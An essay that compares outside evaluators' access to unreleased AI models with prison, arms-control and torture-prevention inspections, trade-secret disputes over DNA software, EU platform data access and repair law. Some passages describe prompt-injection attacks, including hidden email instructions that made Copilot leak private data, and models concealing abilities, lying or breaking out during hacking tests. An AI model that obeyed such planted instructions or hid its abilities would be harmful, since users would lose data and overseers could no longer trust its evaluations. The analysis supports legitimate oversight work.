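In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for access to two places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. The agency suspected Iran might have used or stored nuclear material there in the early 2000s. Iran refused, saying that the questions rested on fabricated intelligence from a hostile country and that such claims did not oblige it to grant access.

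Iran was mainly disputing the agency's grounds for asking. Managed access, such as covering equipment or limiting samples, can protect secrets inside a building, but it would not have settled that dispute. Iran's objection had some basis, since a rival could feed inspectors false leads to see inside a country's military sites. But if a country could reject any question that began with foreign intelligence, inspectors could seldom follow up evidence of a hidden programme.

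In June the agency's governing board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran and the agency reached an agreement. Inspectors had taken samples at both places by the end of September. The samples contained particles of man-made uranium, which Iran did not explain to the agency's satisfaction.

The delay of more than seven months did not prevent this finding, because traces of uranium can survive for years. Other evidence, such as the presence of a detainee, does not last nearly as long.

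### Consent, publicity and withdrawal

All these inspectors depend on the consent of governments, which can withdraw it. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily, without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. A country can leave the European torture convention by giving 12 months' notice.

The torture-prevention bodies can do little to a government that stays in the treaty but refuses a visit. The European committee can issue a public statement if two-thirds of its members agree. The UN subcommittee has to ask a separate body, the Committee against Torture, to issue one. The threat of publicity has some force because both bodies normally work in confidence and let the government decide whether to publish a report. Australia, for example, received the UN subcommittee's report in June 2023 and asked for its publication in December. AI evaluators mostly want to publish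 from the start, so threatening publicity would give them less leverage.

Arms inspectors have somewhat stronger backing, because the IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if its members agree. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights are legally binding, but the court has no officers who can force a prison to admit visitors, and a journalist who was refused an interview may be awarded money years later without ever getting the interview.

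The UN subcommittee can also suspend a visit. It had done so three times before its visit to Australia, according to University of Technology Sydney's *UN torture prevention team halts Australian visit* (2022). Azerbaijan and Ukraine later let it finish, while the visit to Rwanda ended in 2018 without a report. Four cases are too few to establish how well suspension works, but the two resumed visits suggest that it can persuade a government to cooperate if that government wants the visit completed.

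Leaving also has a downside for detainees. When the subcommittee cut short its visit to Australia, it gave up the rest of its programme, including places that might have admitted it. But staying would have let two Australian states choose what it saw and still say that international monitors had inspected the country.

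## How courts and regulators have judged security claims by private firms

A company that cites security to keep outsiders from examining its product usually has sales to protect as well. Judges and regulators therefore have less reason to trust its account of the danger than that of a prison governor who turns visitors away. They have had to decide how much evidence to require, and from whom, in disputes over DNA software, social media data, repairs and hacking research.

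### The code behind a DNA match

When several people have handled a gun, a crime laboratory may be unable to separate their DNA. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses such mixtures by calculating a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it with how probable it is if an unrelated person did. Defendants have asked for the program's source code so that their own experts can look for mistakes. Cybergenetics objects that competitors could use the code to copy the program. This objection is commercial, and the company does not claim that a leak would endanger the public.

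Martell Chubbs faced trial in California for a 1977 murder. One laboratory calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share the DNA profile on the evidence. Cybergenetics, using its TrueAllele software, reported that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the software's code to question the company's founder, Mark Perlin, about the accuracy of that figure. The trial judge ordered disclosure and offered a protective order limiting who could see the code and what they could do with it. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecutors refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results from the trial.

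The California Court of Appeal, in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), reversed the disclosure order. The court applied a test from civil lawsuits over trade secrets:

1. The owner must establish that the information is a trade secret.
2. The person who wants it must show specifically why it is relevant and necessary to the case.
3. The owner must then show what would be wrong with disclosing it under a protective order.

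Chubbs failed to show that he needed the code. His DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, said that only the code would allow a full check of the result, but did not explain how he would use it. Chubbs already had manuals, patent documents and published articles, and Cybergenetics had offered to run some extra tests on data he supplied. The court therefore never had to decide whether a protective order would prevent the irreparable harm Perlin predicted, as the trial judge had thought it would.

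A court could make this showing of need impossible by requiring defendants to identify errors in code they have never seen. It can instead accept an explanation of how an expert would look for errors, which Corey Pickett provided six years later.

Prosecutors in New Jersey had charged Pickett over a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that he was entitled to the code and the records of its development under a protective order. It told trial judges to consider:

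- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court could safeguard the company's intellectual property;
- anything else relevant that is unique to the case.

Pickett's expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had reviewed the code of two similar programs. He explained in a 24-page statement which materials he needed from Cybergenetics and how software engineers use them to find defects. The court also looked at what code reviews had found elsewhere. After a federal judge forced New York City to disclose the code of its Forensic Statistical Tool, reviewers found an undocumented step that dropped some of the genetic data and made the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The city had used the program in thousands of prosecutions before abandoning it.

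The court's other main example, the program STRmix, is weaker. STRmix (2021) published a correction saying that some briefs in the case had misstated facts about the program. The court acknowledged that testing, rather than reading the code, had first exposed the errors in STRmix. It also accepted that faults in other programs did not prove that TrueAllele had any.

Cybergenetics relied on 36 validation studies, in which it or crime laboratories had run TrueAllele on DNA samples. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. The judges thought that none of the studies tested whether the code correctly carried out the published method. They also pointed out that an expert can check a breathalyser against a blood test, but nobody knows the true value of a likelihood ratio.

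### What the fear of leaks changed

By the time of Pickett's appeal, Cybergenetics was willing to let a defence expert inspect the code. Both sides agreed that the judge should issue a protective order but disagreed about its terms. The company and the prosecution wanted the expert to read the code under supervision, copy nothing and take notes only by hand. They also wanted an automatic payment of $1 million if anyone mishandled the material, even through carelessness, and $3 million of liability insurance.

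This offer failed partly because of Perlin's own estimate that a person could read about ten lines of the code an hour. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, so an expert who could not run the program or search it with software would need 17,000 hours, or roughly eight and a half years of full-time work, to read it all.

The judges could find no other case with such an automatic penalty. A federal court in California that hears some of the world's most valuable patent disputes has a model protective order that includes no such payment. Anyone who deliberately leaked the code would still risk prosecution for contempt of court, and a lawyer could lose her licence. The defence had also offered to exclude any expert with a commercial interest in a competing program. The judges left the details to the trial court and said it could still require handwritten notes, although they thought this might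 be impractical.

The New Jersey judges accepted that the code was a valuable secret and did not ask Cybergenetics to name an expert who had leaked such a secret. They treated the risk of a leak as a reason to set conditions on access, then considered whether the ordinary conditions would be enough. Cybergenetics could not show that its code needed more protection than the software at issue in patent cases between competitors.

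Most courts have nevertheless sided with Cybergenetics. The company's own list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, covers 24 state cases. New Jersey and Virginia are the only states where it shows disclosure orders that no higher court had overturned. The list omits a federal case in Pennsylvania, where, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), a judge ordered disclosure a few weeks after the *Pickett* ruling. Courts have also refused access to STRmix. Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018) reports that an appeal court ordered a trial judge to deny a defendant access to the program, its code and its developer's internal validation studies.

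The best argument for refusing the defence access to a program's source code is that the defence can test the program without it. Bove (2026) made this argument for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a gun case involving the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele. Anderson's lawyers had received the program's algorithm and a log of changes to its code. They could also use a computer running the program to test it on about 27,000 DNA profiles. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, had run five unaffiliated programs on the same evidence and got similar likelihood ratios. The court therefore refused to allow "a fishing expedition" through the code.

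This reasoning works well for errors that show up in the results. An expert can give TrueAllele a mixture of DNA from known people and see whether it picks out someone who did not contribute. But she cannot easily tell whether a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the figure in Anderson's case, should have been 11.5 million. Agreement with the other programs provides some reassurance, although Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

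Judges also disagree about who is qualified to say that the code matters. In its February 2026 *Order Regarding TrueAllele Admissibility*, the Superior Court of Dodge County, Georgia, gave no weight to the testimony of Adams, whose statement had helped Pickett win. The court held that computer science was not the relevant scientific field. If only DNA analysts can judge the program, courts will give little weight to a programmer's reasons for wanting the code.

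Access to the code does not guarantee that a defendant will succeed. In a later case, the defence did a limited review of STRmix's code, but the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) still refused to exclude the program's results.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

In those trials, the outsider had to persuade a judge that he needed the code. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a regular procedure for getting data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act has no equivalent provision.

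Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many of the largest is Ireland. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content, or to judge how well the platform is dealing with one. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

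The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose at least one other way of providing the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

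Suppose researchers ask for records of what a platform recommended to a million users, and the platform replies that the records reveal how it detects fake accounts. The platform cannot simply refuse, and must consider safer ways to share the records before the regulator hears its objection. It could remove the detection signals, for example, or let the researchers analyse the records on its own secure machines. The California court never required Cybergenetics to consider such alternatives.

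The European Commission adopted detailed rules in a delegated act in July 2025, and they took effect that October. The rules set up a single website for applications and require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know what they can ask for. The regulator specifies how researchers will get access, and for sensitive data it can require a secure processing environment, a controlled system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. A platform that disagrees with the regulator's decision on its objection can ask for mediation.

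Enforcement has so far mostly concerned a different part of Article 40, which requires platforms to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including a breach of this requirement. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, such as by scraping (copying web pages automatically), and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

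The fine also covered two other breaches, concerning X's blue checkmarks and its advertising records, so it doesn't show the penalty for refusing researchers alone. The case also shows little about how a regulator would treat a serious security objection, because a platform can rarely claim that public data is too dangerous for researchers to see.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

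American researchers had no comparable procedure in 2021, when Facebook shut out a team from New York University. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the team's project, which studied political advertising with a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the advertisements that Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its research tools.

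Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to share it. The company also said it was acting in line with the privacy programme required by its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about the volunteers' friends.

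Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since corrected its account. He was disappointed that the company had not contacted the agency beforehand, as it had promised. The letter undermined Facebook's legal justification but did not require it to readmit the researchers.

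Facebook had a better reason for caution than most companies because it could point to documented misuse by an academic. Aleksandr Kogan of Cambridge University had built a personality quiz that collected data about its users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and the scandal led to the settlement that Facebook was now citing. But most of the 87 million had never used Kogan's app, whereas the New York volunteers had chosen to share the advertisements they saw. The Kogan case was a good reason to check what Ad Observer collected, but it did little to justify shutting the project down after Mozilla had checked.

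### Independent repair

Makers of phones, cars and farm machinery often restrict who can get the parts, manuals and diagnostic software for a repair. They say an untrained person may get hurt, or a repair shop could expose the owner's data or weaken the product's security. The FTC asked manufacturers and their critics for evidence and held a workshop in July 2019. In its report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix* (2021), the FTC found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications.

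On physical safety, manufacturers had no factual support for claiming that their authorised repairers were more careful than independent ones. On cybersecurity, the FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were either more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. This finding shows that manufacturers had restricted repairs for years without collecting the evidence needed to justify doing so. Campaigners sometimes overstate the finding, which does not show that independent shops are equally safe.

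Some of the dangers are real. A lithium-ion battery can catch fire if someone punctures it while replacing it. But people will try to replace batteries anyway, and a manual that explains how to do it safely reduces the danger.

The report did not change the law. In July 2021 the FTC voted unanimously to step up enforcement against unlawful repair restrictions, and in January 2025 it sued the tractor maker Deere over its control of repair software. Several states, including New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon and Colorado, have passed laws that require manufacturers to provide parts, tools and manuals for many products. New York's law includes two narrow exceptions. Manufacturers do not have to give out passwords that override security features, and they can supply a complete assembly instead of a single part when installing the part incorrectly could injure someone.

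A dispute in Massachusetts shows how a specific security objection can be met without denying access. In 2020 voters approved a law that gave car owners and independent garages access to the data that cars send wirelessly. Carmakers sued to block it. In June 2023 the federal road safety regulator told them not to comply, because open remote access could let a distant hacker take control of moving cars. By August it had accepted a compromise in which garages connect by short-range wireless, such as Bluetooth, so a mechanic next to the car can read the data over a connection that a hacker in another country cannot use. The regulator did not wait for anyone to hack a car this way, but it described the danger precisely enough to make a safer method of access possible.

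### Looking for flaws without permission

Someone who tests a company's computers without permission may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because people exceed their access only if they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are closed to them.

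The Court left open whether a contract or policy can close off part of a computer, or whether only a technical barrier can. After *Van Buren*, the federal appeals court that also heard Anderson's case ruled in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* that breaking workplace computer policies does not make an employee's use "unauthorized", as Cozen O'Connor's *Notice of Appeal* (2026) reports. On this reading, a researcher with an ordinary account who asks a chatbot forbidden questions is probably not committing a federal hacking offence. Using someone else's login would be riskier. Opening a new account after a ban is also risky, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a firm broke the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

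The Justice Department added some protection in May 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The researcher must test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

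Copyright law can also restrict research, because Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing the digital locks on protected works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and one has covered good-faith security research since 2015. It applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired and to computers whose owner has given permission. It is therefore of little help to researchers studying models that run on a developer's servers, because the developer owns the servers and would have to give permission.

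In 2024 researchers asked for a separate exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea, but the head of the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. Applicants must show that the ban is hurting their work, and the Copyright Office concluded that most of the obstacles the researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' terms of service and control of their own platforms. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

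The Justice Department's policy therefore only partly covers AI red-teaming. A researcher who shows that a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI assistant send out its user's files has found a security flaw in the ordinary sense, and the policy probably protects her. It less clearly protects someone who tests whether a model gives worse advice to women or will explain how to grow a pathogen, because such behaviors may not count as security flaws.

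Neither researcher has any protection against losing her account. Companies can also sue for breach of contract even when hacking law does not help them. LinkedIn tried to stop the data company hiQ from scraping public profiles, and an appeals court held in 2022 that the scraping probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. The 2024 proposal for an AI safe harbour was meant to fill this gap in protection.

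### Who had to produce evidence

| Dispute | Who had to produce evidence | Did they? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code in criminal trials | The defendant, to show that he needed the code; then the company, to show why a protective order would not be enough | Pickett did and Chubbs did not. Cybergenetics could not justify its special terms in New Jersey, and did not have to in California |
| Platform data in the EU | Researchers, to show need and good data security; a platform that objects must identify the vulnerability and propose an alternative | The case against X concerned public data, so it did not test this |
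| New York University's study of Facebook | Nobody, because Facebook could close the accounts without approval | Facebook cited an FTC settlement that did not require it to exclude the researchers |
| Independent repair | Nobody at first; the FTC then asked manufacturers for evidence | Mostly not |
| Good-faith security research | Prosecutors, to prove a crime; researchers, to obtain a copyright exemption | Security researchers got an exemption, and AI researchers did not |

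Companies seldom had to produce evidence before they shut people out. Facebook closed the accounts and manufacturers withheld their manuals on their own authority, and officials questioned their reasons only afterwards. Officials found most of those reasons weak, but this did little for the people who had been excluded. *Nixing the Fix* did not by itself give any repair shop a manual, and Levine's letter did not restore Edelson's account.

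Where a procedure existed for deciding on access, outsiders usually had to explain why they needed access before the company had to explain anything. This order is reasonable because nobody should have to disclose a secret to someone who has no use for it, but it favours people who can afford an expert like Adams. Pickett had a public defender and support from several national organisations, while Chubbs's case rested mainly on short statements from his lawyer and one expert.

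None of these procedures required a company to prove that an outsider had already misused access. Cybergenetics could have justified stricter terms in New Jersey by explaining how its code would leak under an ordinary protective order. Under Article 40, a platform can rely on a vulnerability nobody has exploited yet, if it also offers researchers another way to do their work.

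## Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

Judging the refusal of the six evaluators by any of these tests requires a few more facts, all invented here. The team wants to know whether the unreleased checkpoint hides some of its hacking ability. It has offered to work in a locked room at the developer's office, on the developer's machines, and to take away only notes the developer has read. The developer refuses because someone could steal the weights, and offers API access to the finished model instead. Hundreds of its employees already work with the weights, and a rival developer has given a similar team access on the terms this team proposes.

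Under current law, the team has no right of access, so none of the standards below applies to the refusal. The exercise is to work out what the developer would have to prove if the team had the kind of right each standard protects.

### One refusal under five standards

Under the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Safley* (1987), the developer would probably win. Theft is a plausible danger and each visitor adds an opportunity for it, so the refusal is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. The developer would not need an example of such a theft. In *Turner*, Justice Stevens searched the record for proof that prisoners' letters had led to an escape plot or gang violence, but the majority thought its test did not require any. API access to the finished model would count as an alternative, however poor. The rival's practice would count for little, since the Court does not require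 every prison to allow what one prison allows. Courts also defer to officials when requests come from outside the prison. Justia's summary of *Thornburgh v. Abbott* (1989), a case about publications sent to prisoners, describes "considerable deference" to officials who weigh security against outsiders' demands.

The team's best argument would be that the locked room is an easy alternative. In the part of *Turner* on marriage, the majority noted that no official had testified that easy alternatives to the marriage restriction would be inadequate. The team might win if the developer already runs a suitable room for its own staff and cannot say why visitors could not use it, but would probably lose if the developer would have to build one. The refusal must also be neutral, so the developer would struggle to defend it if it admitted friendly evaluators and turned critics away.

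The statute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015) would reverse most of this. The developer would have to prove that refusing these six people was the least restrictive way to protect the weights. Reaves (2024), in *Keeping the Faith*, stresses that *Holt* requires officials to prove this rather than merely explain their decision. The offer of API access would no longer help the developer, because the Court faulted a lower court for counting the other ways Holt could practise his religion. The employees and the rival's visitors would matter a great deal. The developer would lose unless it could show a risk that the locked room did not prevent.

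The UN torture-prevention treaty allows objections to a visit only on urgent and temporary grounds, so the permanent risk of theft would not qualify. If the developer found an intruder in its network on the morning of the visit, it could postpone the visit until it had removed him. Postponement can do less damage here than in a prison, where guards may use the time to move a detainee. The developer can give the team a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so the team can later confirm that it is examining the same file. Postponement could still delay the findings until after the model's release.

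Managed access, as in nuclear inspections, depends on what the outside team needs to see. A team looking for a hidden ability needs the checkpoint's activations and permission to fine-tune a disposable copy. It does not need to take the weights away, and probably does not need a description of the architecture, so the developer may refuse both. API access to the finished model would not be enough, because it reveals too little about the checkpoint.

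Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the team would first have to be independent of commercial interests. A non-profit might qualify, but a firm that sells tests to AI developers might not. To restrict a qualifying team's access, the developer would then have to identify a significant vulnerability and propose another way to do the research, and the locked room would be a good proposal.

| Standard | What the developer would have to prove | Likely result |
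|---|---|---|
| *Turner* deference | Very little; the team would have to show that the refusal was unreasonable | The refusal stands, unless a suitable room already exists |
| Strict statute, as in *Holt* | Nothing short of refusing these six people would protect the weights | The refusal fails |
| Torture-prevention treaty | An urgent, compelling and temporary danger at this site | The refusal fails, though a short postponement is possible |
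| Managed access | Whatever it hides is unnecessary for the team's question, or the team can answer the question another way | The visit goes ahead without a copy of the weights |
| Digital Services Act | A significant vulnerability, and an adequate alternative | The team works on the developer's machines, if it qualifies as independent |

If the team wanted to take the weights to its own office, the developer could almost certainly refuse under all five, because the team could answer the same question on the developer's premises at far less risk.

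### Measuring a substitute

Managed access and the Digital Services Act both depend on whether the developer's substitute is good enough. Judges have mostly had to rely on witnesses to decide this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, propose a way to measure it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

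The value of a deeper view of the model depended on the audit. Extra queries and larger probes helped more than a deeper view in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. The deeper view was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. In the third audit, which looked for lies by four large language models, giving the probe access to a first hidden layer (a stage of processing between input and output) was crucial. For unfamiliar kinds of lies, more access did not always help, though a larger probe did.

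Based on these results, a developer could fairly offer bias auditors more queries instead of access to the model's internals. The six evaluators have a stronger case for internal access, though they may not need to see everything, because a model that conceals an ability is more like a lying model than a biased one.

The evidence is limited because two of the three audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained for the purpose, and a cleverer auditor might do better than the probes with the same resources. Someone also needs full access to measure how well API access substitutes for it, so a developer's assertion that API access is adequate does not establish this.

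The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack might have failed a test of this kind. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They learned a good deal from transcripts, but a transcript cannot show what the model would have done in a slightly different situation.

If no substitute for access is adequate, the developer and the evaluator can at least say so openly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that internal auditors who cannot get the necessary access give only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. This advice would also suit outside evaluators.

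### Why a developer cannot borrow a warden's deference

In *Turner*, the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to prison officials partly because of their expertise. It also relied on the separation of powers, because running prisons is the job of legislatures and executive officials, and it saw further reason for federal judges to show restraint when the prison belongs to a state. A developer has the expertise but holds no public office, and it may lose sales if an evaluator finds something alarming.

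The best reply is that expertise deserves some weight whoever has it. A judge who overrode a sound warning about the theft of a model could do far more harm than one who wrongly let a reporter into a jail. That is a good reason to hear the developer's security staff, and to accept their account of how a theft might happen unless somebody contradicts it. It is a weaker reason to accept their conclusion that no safe arrangement exists, because the developer has a commercial interest in that conclusion. American judges often defer to company directors too, but mainly when shareholders complain about a business decision, and much less when the directors stand to gain personally.

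The prison comparison fails on rights. Prisoners can invoke the Constitution because a government holds them. With narrow exceptions, the Constitution does not bind private companies, so a developer owes outsiders nothing under *Pell* or *Turner*. In *Overton v. Bazzetta*, Justice Clarence Thomas would have asked whether a prisoner's lawful sentence had taken away the right he claimed (opinions on FindLaw). That question does not apply to a model, because it is not serving a sentence and its developer confines it simply as its owner.

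Evaluators cannot sue a private developer under the Constitution, but the developer also cannot use the main argument for judicial restraint, which is that judges should not take over the work of government. It can still rely on its rights as an owner, but legislatures often limit those. Congress used its spending and commerce powers to pass the statute that helped Holt. The commerce power also covers companies that sell AI models across the country, so Congress could place a similar burden of proof on them.

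The dispute over immigration detention shows why such a law matters. In its guidance for visiting lawmakers, ICE claimed "sole and unreviewable discretion" to refuse or end a visit for security reasons, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. AI developers have roughly the same discretion today over outside access to their systems. Judge Cobb could review ICE's notice rule because Congress had attached a condition to the department's funding.

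### Dangers that prison visitors do not pose

A visitor who helps a prisoner escape frees one person, whom the police can look for, but a visitor who copies a model leaves the original in place, perhaps without anyone noticing, and nobody can recall the copy. This difference is a strong reason for restriction, but mainly of what evaluators may hold. It justifies a firm rule against giving them the weights and close control of any tool that could export the weights, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude someone who only sends queries. The closest parallel is the source code in the DNA cases, which an expert could also have copied whole. The New Jersey judges thought an ordinary protective order would probably be enough, but a leak of that code would have hurt only Cybergenetics.

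Know-how is harder to contain, because no log records what a visitor remembers. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing details of the systems on which the company trains its models. The case shows that such knowledge has a market, though it proves nothing about evaluators, since he was an insider. This risk also favours restriction, and having evaluators work in a locked room does not remove it. The best reply comes from nuclear inspections, where the host may hide information that would help a visitor make a bomb, but the inspection still goes ahead. A developer can similarly hide its most valuable methods from an evaluator, unless they are the subject of the inquiry.

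A prisoner who wants to act outside the walls needs a visitor to carry the message, but a model connected to a visitor's tools may need nobody's help, as the break-ins during the hacking tests of 2026 showed. Ordinary office software can have a related weakness. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot in early 2025, in which hidden instructions in an incoming email could make the assistant send private data to an outsider without the user choosing to share it.

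Their framework nevertheless sets model misbehaviour aside and rates only the risks that people create or worsen, so a developer that relied on it alone would probably underestimate the danger of misbehaviour. That danger is a reason for strict limits on tools and network connections, including for the developer's own staff, whose tests can fail in the same way. It has little to do with who the evaluators are. The six evaluators would need some tools for a hacking test, but in the locked room the developer would supply them and control the network.

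Journalists who visit prisons do not work for competing prisons, but an evaluator may have worked for a developer's competitor last year or may join one next year. Hurel and colleagues list competitors among the likely thieves of AI models. This difference also favours restriction, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to potential acquirers under controlled terms, and a potential acquirer is quite often a competitor. Vetting and waiting periods can deal with evaluators who have ties to competitors, and those ties give the developer no reason to refuse a team that has none.

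### What makes a model easier to visit

If a prison governor says a journalist provoked a prisoner during an interview, nobody can rerun the conversation to check. But an evaluator can record a model's exact inputs and settings, restart it from any point, and change one detail to see whether its behaviour changes. Some randomness remains, but repeated runs show how much. A reviewer could use the same method to settle a dispute between the evaluator and the developer, provided the developer has kept the checkpoint.

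Evaluators can also work on a copy of the model. In *Turner*, the Court deferred most to prison officials where granting a right would have a "ripple effect" on guards and other prisoners. Questioning a copy on a separate machine doesn't disturb the developer's customers or its other research. This advantage depends on the copy staying isolated, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own sealed environment failed. But when evaluators only read activations or ask questions without tools, a separate copy avoids most of the disruption that officials complain of in prison cases.

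A developer can also control what a visitor sees much more finely than a warden can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recounts that OpenAI once gave Apollo Research access to the raw reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models but limited how fast and for how long Apollo could read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. That would protect the secrets, but it is a poor solution if the system belongs to a family of models that the evaluators suspect of deceiving people. The evaluators would then have to check the summaries against a sample of the originals.

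Finally, officials in the cases about jails and asylum centres could point to residents who might not want a camera near them, or to prisoners who might fight over a visitor's attention. Testing a model raises such concerns much less often, because no one is held alongside it. They still arise because transcripts of real use contain customers' conversations, and an inquiry into a company's conduct will involve its employees' messages. But a developer can remove names from a transcript much more easily than officials could hide the residents of a building.

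Whether AI systems have interests of their own is disputed, and the answer would affect both sides of the comparison. If a model can be harmed, testing thousands of copies of it may not be harmless, and inspecting a model would lose some of its advantage over inspecting a prison, where visits can disturb inmates. But outsiders would also have a reason to visit on the model's behalf, as torture inspectors do for detainees, and might want to question it without its owner listening. Neither developers nor evaluators should base the case for or against access on this unsettled question, since the danger to people outside is enough to justify inspection.

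### Ranking the comparisons

The comparison with disputes over private firms' secrets holds best. Those disputes involve an owner with a valuable secret and a commercial motive, an outsider with a reason to look, and a judge or regulator independent of both. An AI developer fits the owner's role exactly, and the Digital Services Act shows that a legislature can give the outsider a right to apply for access. The comparison fails mainly because a stolen model could hurt millions of strangers, whereas a leaked DNA program hurts its maker. That difference calls for stronger security and stricter vetting than a patent case needs, but it does not change who should decide or what the owner should have to explain.

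The commercial examples in *Frontier AI Auditing* need more caution. Besides acquirers, they include financial auditors, penetration testers (people who attack a company's computers at its request) and product-testing laboratories. Companies usually give these outsiders access because they want a sale, a certificate or better security, or because the law requires an audit. So the examples are good evidence that a firm can share secrets safely, but weaker evidence that it should be required to.

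Arms inspection ranks next. Anyone concerned mainly with stolen weights could reasonably rank it first, because it is the only one of these comparisons in which a leaked secret could cause deaths on a large scale and the host may be cheating. Its weakness is that nuclear inspectors work for an international agency under a treaty, while AI evaluators are private people who may depend on the developer's goodwill. Having a public body appoint the evaluators, as the European Commission can, would fix much of this. The method of hiding what inspectors do not need to see applies to AI almost unchanged.

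The strict statutes rank third. The burden in *Holt* fell on a government, but a legislature could put the same burden on a company. The harder problem is that a wrong decision about a model could be permanent, whereas if the Supreme Court was wrong to allow Holt's beard, a prisoner might hide a SIM card in one. The statute can take account of that difference because it lets officials rely on a prediction. A developer could easily show that preventing theft is a compelling interest, but it would still have to show that the locked room was not good enough. A legislature worried about rare but irreversible losses might reasonably put a somewhat lighter burden on the developer when evaluators want to handle the weights.

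The comparison with the torture-prevention treaties is weaker. Those treaties protect people who cannot leave, and they bind governments that agreed to be visited. AI developers have signed nothing comparable, and a model may have no interests to protect. The treaties' limits on the reasons for refusing a visit are still worth copying. A developer could promise that any refusal will name a specific danger and end when the danger ends, and that if it objects to one person, someone else will be admitted instead. The comparison would be stronger if AI systems turned out to have interests that mattered.

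*Turner* deference rests on public office and the separation of powers, and neither applies to a developer. The part of *Turner* most worth keeping is the reason officials lost on the marriage rule, which is that a ban is hard to defend when an easy precaution would serve the same purpose.
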